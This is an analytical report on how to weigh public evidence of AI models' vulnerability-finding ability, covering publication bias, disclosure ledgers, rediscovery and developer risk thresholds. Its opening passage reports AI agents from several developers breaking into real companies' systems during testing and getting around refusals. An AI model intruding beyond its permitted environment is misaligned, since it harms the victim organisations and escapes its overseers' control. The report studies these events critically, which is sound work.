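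The evidence about defended targets is more mixed. Unlike AISI's simulated networks, which had nobody watching for intruders, Hugging Face is a working company with live defences. The agents still got in, so such defences don't reliably keep these models out. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, so the case doesn't show that the agents could stay hidden or do lasting damage against active defenders. Their access to OpenAI's research infrastructure is weaker evidence about outside attackers, because the agents started inside OpenAI's own environment.

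Few criminals could have copied the conditions, because they would have needed a comparable number of agents, an unreleased model and a way around the usual refusals. Refusals matter less as freely downloadable models improve, since users can remove such safeguards from them.

Anthropic's incidents had a different cause. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, describes three in which Anthropic's models were working on capture-the-flag tasks in an outside company's test environment. The instructions described the environment as an offline simulation, but it was connected to the internet, and the models entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic investigated and had disclosed a fourth incident by September 9. Siddik treats the accounts of both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as preliminary because they come from organisations involved in the events, and notes that neither account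 includes a rate of such incidents.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar break-ins. Meta's model broke into one company (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and Google's broke into three (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026).

Models from four developers have gotten into some real systems, so the ability clearly isn't limited to OpenAI's. How impressive each intrusion was depends on the target. Breaking into a real but neglected server through an old, unpatched flaw may take less skill than breaking into AISI's simulated but hardened Zero Energy network. To judge what the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases show about defended companies, outsiders would need to know what protection each victim had, whether anyone there noticed the intrusion, and how many other systems the models had tried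 and failed to enter.

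## Which successes and failures become public

Field evidence usually lacks figures such as the number of failed break-ins. A result passes through several stages before it becomes public, and some results drop out at each stage, rarely at random.

### From scan to announcement

The choice of what to search affects the published success rate. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because software can confirm them and partly because the team knew them well. They also had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, and they started with the highest-rated files. Choices like these, or XBOW's selection of promising websites, raise the number of finds per run, so the published rate overstates how well the system would do on average code. Choosing a target as well tested as OpenBSD has the opposite effect, because the same runs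 would probably find more flaws in ordinary software.

Even the number of targets can be unclear. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 candidate bugs, which would be an average of 82 per project. Anthropic said it scanned more than 1,000 projects, which makes the average at most 23. The 281 is probably the number of projects that had received bug reports, since Anthropic's later figure of 680 counts those. If so, the average of 82 leaves out hundreds of scanned projects for which Anthropic had nothing to report yet.

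People usually leave out failed scans when they decide which runs to write up, which makes AI systems look more capable than they are. *Reproducibility*, a 2025 paper on AI governance, lists the usual reasons researchers don't publish negative results: journals reject them, they take time to write up, and they attract few citations.

A critic who tries a scanner once and reports that it failed may understate its ability. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten configurations of one scanner on flaws that AI had already found, running four identical scans with each configuration. In 62% of the cases where a configuration found a flaw, it did so in only some of the four scans. Because results vary this much, a company that publishes its best scan overstates its tool's ability.

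Triage then removes false alarms. Cloudflare, which tested Mythos Preview, writes that speculative findings from AI models vastly outnumber solid ones, though it considers Mythos Preview a clear improvement. Readers who see only the findings that pass triage will overestimate the model's accuracy. They will also underestimate how many real flaws it found, because thousands of candidates still await review. Because Anthropic sends the most serious-looking candidates to reviewers first, the published flaws are probably more severe than the rest.

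Confirmed findings usually stay under embargo while the maintainers write a patch, so public counts lag behind discoveries. Anthropic currently allows up to 90 days. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts this to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others. A patch can end any of these periods sooner. The change will temporarily distort public counts, because serious flaws that Anthropic reports in December and in February could both become public in March. The monthly total might then double even if the models find no more flaws than before. Embargoes can also overrun. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that were past the 90-day limit and that Anthropic still had not disclosed.

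Some finds never become public, such as flaws that Anthropic's partners patch in their own products without disclosing them. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, estimates that access to Mythos Preview led large US organisations to publish about 36 more flaws each per month, or roughly 470 a month across the 13 organisations. A larger group of about 50 partners reportedly found ten thousand or more serious flaws in one month, so most of those had evidently not appeared in public records. Mosk also cautions that the number of published flaws depends on validation and the decision to publish as well as on discovery.

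Criminals and spies keep their discoveries secret. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI companies handle reports of flaws, notes that flaws may also go unreported because someone fixes them quietly or the attacker remains undetected. For these reasons, public evidence understates what people have achieved with AI.

Finally, an AI's role in a discovery becomes public only if the record names the AI. Stenberg writes that curl received hundreds of vulnerability reports in recent months and that every one involved AI to some extent. Counting only the credits that name a model would therefore miss much of AI's contribution. A credit that names a model can also overstate the AI's contribution if an expert steered the search.

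### One success in a thousand scans

Unreported failures make a published success weaker evidence of capability, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a weak system finds a serious flaw in 0.1% of its scans and a strong one in 2%. If a developer announces a single scan in advance and it finds a serious flaw, the strong system was 20 times as likely as the weak one to produce that result, a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in its favour.

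Now suppose the developer runs 1,000 scans and tells the public only that the system found a serious flaw. By the same formula as for pass@k, the weak system's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. The strong system's chance is almost exactly 100%, so the ratio between them falls to 1 / 0.63, or about 1.6.

| What the public learns | Chance if weak | Chance if strong | What it favours |
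|---|---|---|---|
| One scan, announced beforehand, succeeded | 0.1% | 2% | Strong, 20 to 1 |
| At least one of 1,000 scans succeeded | 63% | Almost 100% | Strong, 1.6 to 1 |
| Exactly 1 of 1,000 scans succeeded | 37% | 0.000003% | Weak, about 11 million to 1 |
| Exactly 20 of 1,000 scans succeeded | Almost 0% | 9% | Strong, overwhelmingly |

A reader who was initially 20% confident that the system was strong would become 83% confident after the announced scan, but only 28% confident after hearing of at least one success in 1,000. The last two rows show what the reader could learn if the developer also published the number of successes. Seven or more would be evidence that the system was strong, and fewer would be evidence that it was weak.

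Real scans are more complicated than this. Some programs contain no serious flaws, repeated scans of the same program aren't independent, and nobody knows the two success rates in advance. But these complications don't make an announcement on its own any stronger as evidence.

### What a published hash proves

Anthropic mainly addresses the secrecy problem by publishing cryptographic hashes, which it first used in April. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string or write a different document that gives the same string.

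According to Anthropic (2026), each hash in its ledger covers a file that names the project, locates the flaw and describes how to reproduce it. The file also records when Claude found the flaw and how severe Claude and the outside firm judged it to be at the time. Anthropic publishes the file when the embargo ends, and anyone can then compute its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

A match proves that this exact file existed by the day the hash appeared in public. Anthropic can't quietly add details it later learned from someone else's report or lower a severity rating that proved too high. Earlier dates rest on Anthropic's word, and its dashboard warns that the "date committed" beside each hash comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Garrity found that Anthropic updated the ledger only in occasional batches, with about three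 months between its launch in May and the next update. The ledger's dates therefore may not show which of two companies found a flaw first.

Until Anthropic reveals a file, its hash proves nothing about the contents. Carlini and colleagues concede that the files could be empty. Once the file is public, outsiders can check that the flaw is real, but they still have to take Anthropic's word for how much of the work the model did.

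The ledger also doesn't count failed runs. More than 30,000 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates have no entry, and a run that finds nothing doesn't produce a candidate. The ledger hasn't always included every public success either. According to Garrity, in June it lacked the only CVE that Anthropic had named in its launch research, although that flaw is now on the dashboard.

The ledger preserves some mistakes. Anthropic never deletes a hash, even if it later withdraws the finding or marks it as a duplicate, so it can't hide how often it changes its mind. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and a date and can't learn what was wrong.

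### Publishing attempts and verdicts

Hashes don't show how many runs a developer made or what they cost, but the developer can report both. Carlini and colleagues reported these figures for OpenBSD and FFmpeg. The several hundred FFmpeg runs cost roughly $10,000 and found several important flaws. Such figures let readers estimate what a similar search might cost an attacker. But the developer still decides which searches to describe, and OpenBSD and FFmpeg are two of the more than 1,000 projects that Anthropic scanned.

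The same post reports a less publicised but more informative result. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in data) in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-step severity scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest steps, a handful on the next two, and ten on the highest, where it took full control of the program's execution. The two older Claude models each caused 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest steps and one on the third.

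More than 90% of Mythos Preview's runs therefore failed to cause any crash, which a list of its finds would not show. The older models had the same targets and number of attempts, so a larger search can't explain the difference. Ten full takeovers against none is good evidence of improvement, although Anthropic ran the test itself and nobody outside the company can repeat it with the same model and set-up.

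*HoF-Bench* recommends that scanner evaluations include both the combined results of repeated scans and the number of findings sent to reviewers. The second figure matters because a tool can find more real flaws simply by flagging more code, leaving reviewers to sort out the false alarms.

Maintainers can publish their verdicts too. The curl project now handles low- and medium-severity reports in public, so anyone can see and dispute the rejections, which Anthropic's dashboard doesn't count.

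Curl's public verdicts are also biased, because the project keeps reports of high- and critical-severity flaws private until it has a fix. Stenberg says an Anthropic employee used Anthropic's OSS Scanner to find a high-severity flaw, one of the worst in curl in a long time. That flaw wasn't among the scanner's 45 reports with public verdicts, which on their own would suggest that the scanner finds only minor problems. Maintainers also can't count scans that found nothing, because nobody reports those to them.

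### Lessons from medical trials

Medicine has long had a similar problem, because trials in which a drug works are more likely to appear in journals. The main remedy is for researchers to enter each trial in a public registry before it begins and name the main outcome they will measure. Others can then see if the results are never reported.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Registration became common in the later period, and researchers who had named their main outcome in advance could no longer switch to a more favorable one. But registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary care for heart patients also improved, which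 makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit.

Registering a trial doesn't force anyone to publish its results. Rasmussen, Lee and Bero (2009), in *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, noted that most registered trials of cancer treatments remained unpublished. *The relationship between study findings and publication outcome in anesthesia research* found that the bias towards publishing positive results fell markedly after registration became mandatory, but did not disappear.

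A registered hacking test would name the model, the software, the number of runs, the budget and what counts as a serious flaw. AI researchers have proposed registration more generally. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) urges journals and conferences to encourage or require it, and reviewers to ask how many configurations the authors tried. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI tests, asks whether the testers published a plan before building the test and how they chose the tasks.

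Announcing the targets of a hacking test could attract attackers. The developer could instead publish a hash of its plan before the first run, then reveal the plan and all the results once the embargoes end.

Secret practice runs would be harder to prevent here than in drug trials, which take years and involve many patients. The OpenBSD runs cost less than $20 each on average, so a company could search a hundred programs and then register a test on the five where it had already succeeded. An outside body would therefore need to choose the targets, and preferably run the test.

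### Who benefits from which number

Most publishers of these figures, including Anthropic and VulnCheck, have something to sell. Echo, which compiled Help Net Security's figures, sells software supply-chain security. Epoch AI relays a claim by AISLE, which sells a rival tool, that small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Some of curl's maintainers sell support for it, so they have a reason to fix real flaws but also to protect curl's reputation.

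Commercial interests can affect which units a company uses as well as which results it publishes. XBOW compares models on its private web-hacking benchmark by their odds of success, which is the success rate divided by the failure rate. An improvement from 80% to 90% raises the odds from 4 to 9, which looks like a much bigger advance.

AI companies also supply much of the evidence about criminal use of their models, as Bengio and colleagues note, and they decide which cases to publish. A report of misuse can show that a company is watching its customers and that its model is powerful, but it can also embarrass the company. It is hard to know whether the incentive to publish or to withhold is stronger, so the number of published cases is a poor guide to how common misuse is.

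Critics can also claim more than the evidence supports. Schneier objected to the missing details, but he also stated that Mythos was no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Showing this would require much of the same missing data, especially how many runs each model needed on the same software.

When a publisher has a commercial interest in a figure, readers have good reason to ask what it left out, though the figure may still be true. Admissions that hurt the publisher deserve more weight. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines but couldn't turn it into a working exploit. A company that wanted only to impress people would probably have left that out. Readers still can't tell from one such admission how many other attempts failed.

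## Would the flaw have been found anyway?

A developer could publish every run, cost and rejected finding and still overstate what its model contributed. Suppose Mythos Preview finds a flaw in a well-tested library. An older or cheaper model might have found the same flaw. The developer might have paid for far more searching than anyone had before. The hard part might have depended on the harness, or on the experts who built and steered it. Somebody else might have reported the flaw a month later. Counterfactual attribution means working out how much of a result would have happened without the system that gets the credit.

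Whether the flaw would have been found anyway affects what we can conclude about danger from its discovery. If the discovery depended on a large budget, an attacker with enough money could do the same with a model already on sale. If a cheap model would have been enough, withholding Mythos Preview protected few people, but AI in general is more dangerous than its critics assume. A discovery is evidence of a new capability in a particular model only to the extent that other models, given the same help and budget, would have missed the flaw.

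### A hundred million dollars of searching

Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs of 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Mozilla and the Linux project. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026) reports about 1,500 for June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Epoch AI (2026) later revised the record set before Mythos from roughly 440 to roughly 490, which lowers the multiple to about three.

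The timing is consistent with both the arrival of a better model and a surge in spending. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the total. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $20,000, so $100 million would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size. A model no better than its predecessors would probably have found many flaws with that budget. However, the $100 million is a maximum, and the partners may not have used all of it by May.

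The 21 organisations are also a poor match for the companies that had access to the model. Adobe, Oracle and Intel are on Epoch AI's list but weren't among the named launch partners, though some may have been among the 40 or so unnamed organisations with access. Epoch AI adds that greater interest in looking for bugs may have caused part of the rise.

Mosk addresses that last problem by comparing companies that had Mythos Preview with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Disclosures by the companies with access more than doubled relative to those by the Chinese companies, whereas worldwide enthusiasm for AI bug-hunting should have raised both groups' numbers. Publicity can't easily explain the timing either, because disclosures by the companies with access nearly doubled in March, when some already had the model but Anthropic hadn't yet announced it.

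But the partners received the model and the credits together, so the comparison measures their combined effect. The Chinese companies also had access to weaker models. To separate the model's effect from that of the credits, Anthropic would have had to give some companies the same credits for an older Claude model.

### Cheap models and isolated code

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, tested the first explanation within days of Anthropic's announcement. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes the test, which used two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system and the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. AISLE extracted the faulty code, added some context and asked eight cheap models for a single answer each, without tools. The OpenBSD question also pointed the models towards the faulty logic.

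All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Only one worked out the OpenBSD flaw in full. Another worked out part of it, and a third described the code as robust. Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security comes more from the system built around a model than from the model itself.

A reader then noticed that one of the models still reported a vulnerability after FreeBSD had fixed the code. AISLE tested six models three times each on both the faulty and the repaired code. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of the 18 on the repaired code. A report was only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was present, so it would be almost useless to someone with thousands of functions to check. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, was right in all six of its runs.

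Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave models the whole file, closer to what Mythos Preview had. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports eight runs per flaw for each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. No run produced a fully correct account of either flaw. GPT-5.4 came closest on the FreeBSD flaw, naming the right function as its main finding and explaining part of the problem in two of its eight runs. Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven runs but listed a different finding first.

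When Semgrep showed the models only the faulty function, the leading three identified the FreeBSD flaw every time. None met Semgrep's highest standard even then, so that standard is strict. The OpenBSD flaw remained hard to identify. Opus 4.6 described it fully in one of eight runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it in all eight.

Semgrep and AISLE both found that the FreeBSD flaw is easy to see once someone has isolated the code, and that the OpenBSD flaw is hard to see even then. They disagree about which task matters. Semgrep argues that narrowing the search is most of the work, while AISLE replies that a well-designed harness can do the narrowing.

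Eight runs are also too few to show that a large search with an older model would have missed a flaw. If a model has a 10% chance of finding the flaw each time it is run on the right file, it will fail all eight runs 43% of the time. In 30 runs, it would almost always find the flaw at least once. But a searcher wouldn't know the right file in advance and would have to pay for 30 runs on every file. Whether an older model "could" have found a flaw therefore depends partly on how much anyone would have spent on the search.

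AISLE answered the objection about hints with a simple scanner that sends every file in a program to a cheap model and has the model review its own findings several times. Fort reports in *System Over Model* that six models using this scanner found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs when given the whole file. They wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file. The models were therefore 13 times as likely to report the flaw when it was present, up from 1.5 times, which is a large improvement for a scanner that cannot run code.

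However, the scanner's designers knew which flaw they needed it to catch and had tuned its instructions for that type of flaw, memory errors. Fort doesn't claim that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw. When AISLE ran the scanner on the full FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and AISLE then examined the 30 to 40 rated highest. The 13 successes don't establish that the showcased flaw would have been among those 30 to 40.

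The kernel scan did find real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and AISLE reported another that had apparently been in the code for 26 years, though FreeBSD hadn't yet judged its severity. All of this work, including the tests, cost under $100. Cheap models can evidently find some old flaws in serious software, but the published results don't show that they would have found most of what Mythos Preview did.

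### Six flaws, three models

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a more controlled test with six flaws. Anthropic had described some of them, and the researchers attributed the rest to Mythos with high confidence. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, with the right file or files, the same read-only tools and the same limits on time and tokens. The researchers graded every answer by hand.

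| Model, as labelled in the study | Intended flaw found | Cost of 18 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 18 | $60.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 18 | $88.08 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 18 | $3.50 |

GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts and one of the FFmpeg flaws in two. It also found a second FFmpeg flaw while looking for a different one in the same file. No model found the OpenBSD flaw in nine attempts. The Claude row may describe a much older model than Opus 4.7, because the identifier given for the model is dated May 2025, eleven months before Anthropic released Opus 4.7.

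When the models failed, it was usually because they settled early on some other plausible problem in the file, which suggests that much of the difficulty remains after finding the file. Unlike Mythos Preview, they also couldn't test their ideas by running the program. David and Gervais didn't run Mythos Preview, so nobody knows how it would have scored under the same restrictions.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* is more favourable to the public models. The company argues that the capabilities Anthropic wants to restrict are already available, based on its own replication on flaws in several programs. Like AISLE and Semgrep, it has a commercial interest in the answer.

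All these tests are biased towards Mythos Preview because they use flaws that it found. It has a perfect record on them by definition, and other models get no credit for finding flaws that it missed. A test built from another finder's discoveries would favour that finder instead. *HoF-Bench*, for example, uses 95 CVEs credited to AISLE. Models below the frontier could rediscover most of them when given the vulnerable files, but no single run came close to finding them all. Spreading the same number of scans over several models found more flaws than repeating the scans with one model, because the models missed partly different flaws.

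A fairer way to measure this is to have two models search the same code and compare the flaws they find. In CyberGym's search for zero-days, GPT-4.1 found 4 of the 22 flaws that GPT-5 found, so the older model would have found 18% of the newer model's discoveries anyway. More runs might have raised that figure, and both models are now old. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

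### Who scans first

Comparing tools on live software is also complicated because maintainers fix what each scan finds before the next one begins. Suppose a program has 60 easy flaws and 40 hard ones, and two equally good tools each find 90% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones. The first tool finds 58. After maintainers fix those, 6 easy flaws and 36 hard ones remain, and the second tool finds about 9.

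These numbers are invented, but they show how the order in which two identical tools run can alone make one look six times as good as the other. If the first tool had never run, the second would have found about 49 of the 58 flaws credited to the first.

Mythos Preview found a single vulnerability in curl in May 2026. It was at a disadvantage because, as Stenberg acknowledged, other AI tools had already found many of the easier bugs.

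AISLE was also at a disadvantage because curl had already been searched, yet it did better than Mythos. AISLE (2026) reports that, after the Mythos scan, it found 6 of the 18 CVEs fixed in curl's June release, including a flaw more than 25 years old. It had already searched curl in autumn 2025 and found five. The next most successful AI company found three of the June CVEs, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each.

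Repeated effort may explain some of AISLE's lead. Mythos Preview scanned curl once, in a run by someone outside the project. AISLE had studied curl for months and hasn't said how many scans it ran, what they cost or how much its researchers steered them. Stenberg's post about the single vulnerability had also prompted many more searches. When many groups search the same program, the group that finds the most does so partly by luck, and it has the most reason to write about its results.

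A second round in August allowed a cleaner comparison. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes an August 24 post in which Stenberg wrote that Mythos couldn't find any more flaws and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then sent 29 reports, and curl accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Because Stenberg had already published the other tools' results, AISLE couldn't have picked a weak rival after seeing its own results.

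Even so, a tool will tend to find little in code it has already searched, because the maintainers have fixed its earlier finds. Anthropic's OSS Scanner found five more vulnerabilities in curl in November, so the count of zero in August was probably not the limit of what Anthropic's models could find. However, some of the five may have been in newer code, and Anthropic may have used a different model.

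The two rounds are good evidence that AISLE's system finds flaws that earlier Mythos runs on curl had missed, but they don't show that AISLE used a better model. AISLE says it uses a range of models, sometimes including Anthropic's, so its record is an argument that the harness and the people matter. The comparison is less lopsided for FreeBSD. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three CVEs each for Anthropic and AISLE in one release cycle, after FreeBSD had patched the showcased flaws.

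### What the harness and the people add

Two of the tests on the FreeBSD flaw used GPT-5.4, and their results suggest, but don't establish, that the harness helps. The model was partly right in 2 of 8 runs with Semgrep's plain request and found the flaw in 3 of 3 with AISLE's scanner. If the two set-ups were equally good, a split this uneven in AISLE's favour would still happen about 6% of the time. The two companies also graded answers differently.

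Mozilla's experience supports the same conclusion, since its own search system was already finding many unknown Firefox flaws with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks, another partner, said that AI had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but Epoch AI notes that the company was describing several leading models, including OpenAI's. Neither account includes a figure for how much Mythos Preview added.

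Finding a real flaw doesn't always require expert help. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, describes finding one in six hours with two free AI models. The flaw was in a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 active installations. An outside organisation validated it a day after he reported it, and it received a CVE.

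The AI supplied much of the expertise, including some that engineers had provided in XBOW's case. Otto had decided to avoid abandoned software, where a flaw would hardly matter, and major operating systems, which thousands of experts had already examined. Google's Gemini pointed him to well-made but complex tools in between, and later to plugins that manage files. Otto followed instructions containing terms he didn't understand, but he knew the security industry from reporting on it, which may have helped him judge the suggestions.

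This is strong evidence that some AI-assisted finds don't depend on a skilled person. It also shows that a newcomer didn't need a restricted model to find a flaw of this kind. But it is one case, and a reporter who found nothing after six hours would have had a much weaker story to publish. Plugins account for over 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities, so we can infer little from this case about a beginner's chances against Firefox or OpenBSD. A fair test would give a few dozen beginners the same six hours, half of them without AI, and report how many in each group found a valid flaw.

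### How often people find the same flaw

Security researchers were estimating rediscovery rates long before language models could find vulnerabilities, because governments wanted to know how long a secret flaw would stay secret. Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (RAND Corporation, 2017), studied a private stockpile of zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 6% of the underlying flaws each year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock* (2017), used public bug records for software such as browsers and Android, and estimated that roughly 15–20% of flaws were rediscovered within a year.

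The two rates differ partly because the studies looked at different flaws. A group that stockpiles exploits will favour flaws that others are unlikely to find, while many people search popular browsers at once. If the chance of rediscovery is constant over time, the annual rates imply that others would find between 1.5% and about 5% of flaws during a 90-day embargo, so a flaw would usually stay secret until the embargo ended.

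Accounts from 2026 suggest that collisions have become much more common. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, writes that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. Few people report a flaw after its fix is public, so most of those duplicates probably arrived while the developers were still working on the fix. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, describes independent groups using language models to find the same issue within the embargo period. etn.se's *New problem* reports that maintainers may receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row.

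These are maintainers' impressions rather than measured rates, and a third of Samba's bugs isn't directly comparable with RAND's 6% a year. Other records point to smaller but still substantial overlaps. Duplicates made up 23% of the XBOW reports that owners had decided on by June 2025. According to Garrity, maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them. That is about one for every eleven fixes listed at the time, when Anthropic had yet to reveal most of its findings.

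People are likely to find the same flaws independently when many of them ask similar models similar questions. Stenberg writes that as soon as curl announces a set of CVEs, many researchers feed them to AI models to look for similar mistakes. He thinks that if curl hadn't asked Anthropic to scan its code in November, someone else would probably have found and reported the same problems.

Rediscovery of this kind weakens the case that one particular model is special, but not the case that AI is dangerous, because the other finders were mostly using AI as well. If three groups with ordinary subscriptions find the same serious flaw in a month, a criminal with a subscription could find it too. To show that AI made no difference, people would have to find the flaw without it, and they probably weren't about to do that with older methods when it had survived 27 years of human attention. Still,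 a spy agency might have found it years ago and kept it secret.

Mosk's data allow a rough check on how many of the partners' finds the usual outside researchers would soon have made without access to Mythos Preview. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Presumably the partners had already found some of the flaws these researchers would otherwise have reported.

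Before the launch, each partner published about 26 flaws a month. Afterwards, that figure rose by about 36 relative to the Chinese companies. Suppose outsiders had found all 26, and their finds then fell by 57%, or about 15. The partners and their AI tools would have had to find about 51 more flaws a month, 15 to replace the lost reports and 36 to account for the increase. The lost reports would equal 29% of those 51, so outsiders would probably not have reported most of the extra flaws in the same months. They might have done so later, and the drop may also reflect researchers who moved on because they expected to find less.

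It is harder to tell whether attackers would have found the flaws. Mosk found that attackers exploited the same number of the partners' published flaws within a month as before, but that the share exploited fell by about two thirds. Attackers therefore seem not to have been using most of the extra flaws. If the partners were fixing many flaws that attackers were about to find, the number exploited should eventually fall too, but a few months of data are too little to tell.

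### Changing only the model

To find out what a model contributes, testers would change only the model. They would freeze one version of a program and give several models, including older ones, the same harness, tools and budget. The same reviewers would judge all the findings without knowing which model produced them, and count every distinct valid flaw, whether or not Mythos Preview had ever found it. Each model would need many runs because results vary so much between runs.

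Several published comparisons come fairly close.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Firefox exploit test | Flaws and task | Discovery, since the models started with known flaws |
| Anthropic's test of 7,000 entry points | Programs and number of runs | Equal spending, and maintainers' verdicts on the crashes |
| XBOW's web-hacking benchmark | Tasks | Equal spending, and tasks that outsiders can inspect |
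| David and Gervais | Files, tools, limits and graders | Mythos Preview |
| CyberGym's zero-day search | Programs | Current models |

The Firefox test gives the clearest result, but it measured how well models exploit flaws that someone had already found, rather than whether those flaws would have been found anyway. Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting them than Opus 4.6. It produced 181 working exploits to Opus 4.6's two, a gap that luck can't explain, and Anthropic adds that it got partway in 29 further attempts.

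XBOW's evaluation is closer to discovery. The company compared Mythos Preview with other leading models on its private benchmark and judged it substantially better than earlier models at finding possible vulnerabilities, especially when it could read the source code. XBOW also noted that GPT-5.5 was much cheaper to run. But web applications differ from operating systems and browsers, and Epoch AI couldn't confirm further details of the benchmark with XBOW.

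Epoch AI thinks that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. That could still matter a great deal, since human review is the bottleneck. Epoch AI's view is an inference from scattered evidence, because no public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code is hard enough to separate the best models.

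Giving two models equal budgets can mean giving them the same number of runs or the same amount of money. Fort estimates that Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. Suppose Mythos Preview finds a certain flaw in 10% of runs and Opus 4.6 finds it in 2%, with runs of equal length. With the same number of runs, Mythos Preview finds the flaw five times as often. With the same amount of money, Opus 4.6 gets five runs for each Mythos Preview run, and its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%, compared with 10% for Mythos Preview. Comparing equal numbers of runs is a better measure of skill, but comparing equal spending better shows what an attacker gains from access to the new model.

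The harness needs similar care, since a harness built for one model may handicap the others. Testers could run an old and a new model in both a simple harness and an elaborate one. If Opus 4.6 in the elaborate harness found nearly as many flaws as Mythos Preview, and far more than it found in the simple one, the harness would account for most of the discoveries.

Much of this is still possible for the April 2026 finds. Mozilla has its own search system and the Firefox code from before the 271 fixes. Opus 4.6 dates from February, before Mozilla published those fixes. Someone could run Opus 4.6 on the old code, without internet access and on the same budget, and count how many of the 271 flaws it finds and how many others.

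## How evaluators weigh field evidence against test scores

Controlled comparisons of this kind take months, and a developer usually has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has run them. Most large AI developers have published frameworks that set the level of hacking ability at which they take extra precautions. To judge whether a model has reached that level, they consider benchmark scores, trials on real software and, less often, events outside the laboratory.

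### What the thresholds require

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of about ten companies. The table paraphrases the thresholds of three of those companies, in the versions the paper compared.

| Framework | A model reaches the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2: High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
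| The same framework: Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

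None of these definitions specifies a test, a passing score or a number of real flaws a model must find, so each developer chooses its own evidence and decides when it has enough. The consequences of reaching a threshold are clearer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model rated High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model rated Critical needs such safeguards even during development.

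Jackson and colleagues object to undefined words such as "meaningful" and "reasonably", and to thresholds that treat danger as yes-or-no instead of as a probability. They also object to comparing each new model with earlier AI models, because a series of small, acceptable increases in danger can add up to an unacceptable risk. A few thresholds are more precise. The developer Magic uses a tenfold fall in the cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI's 2023 draft suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity, but the company later dropped that figure.

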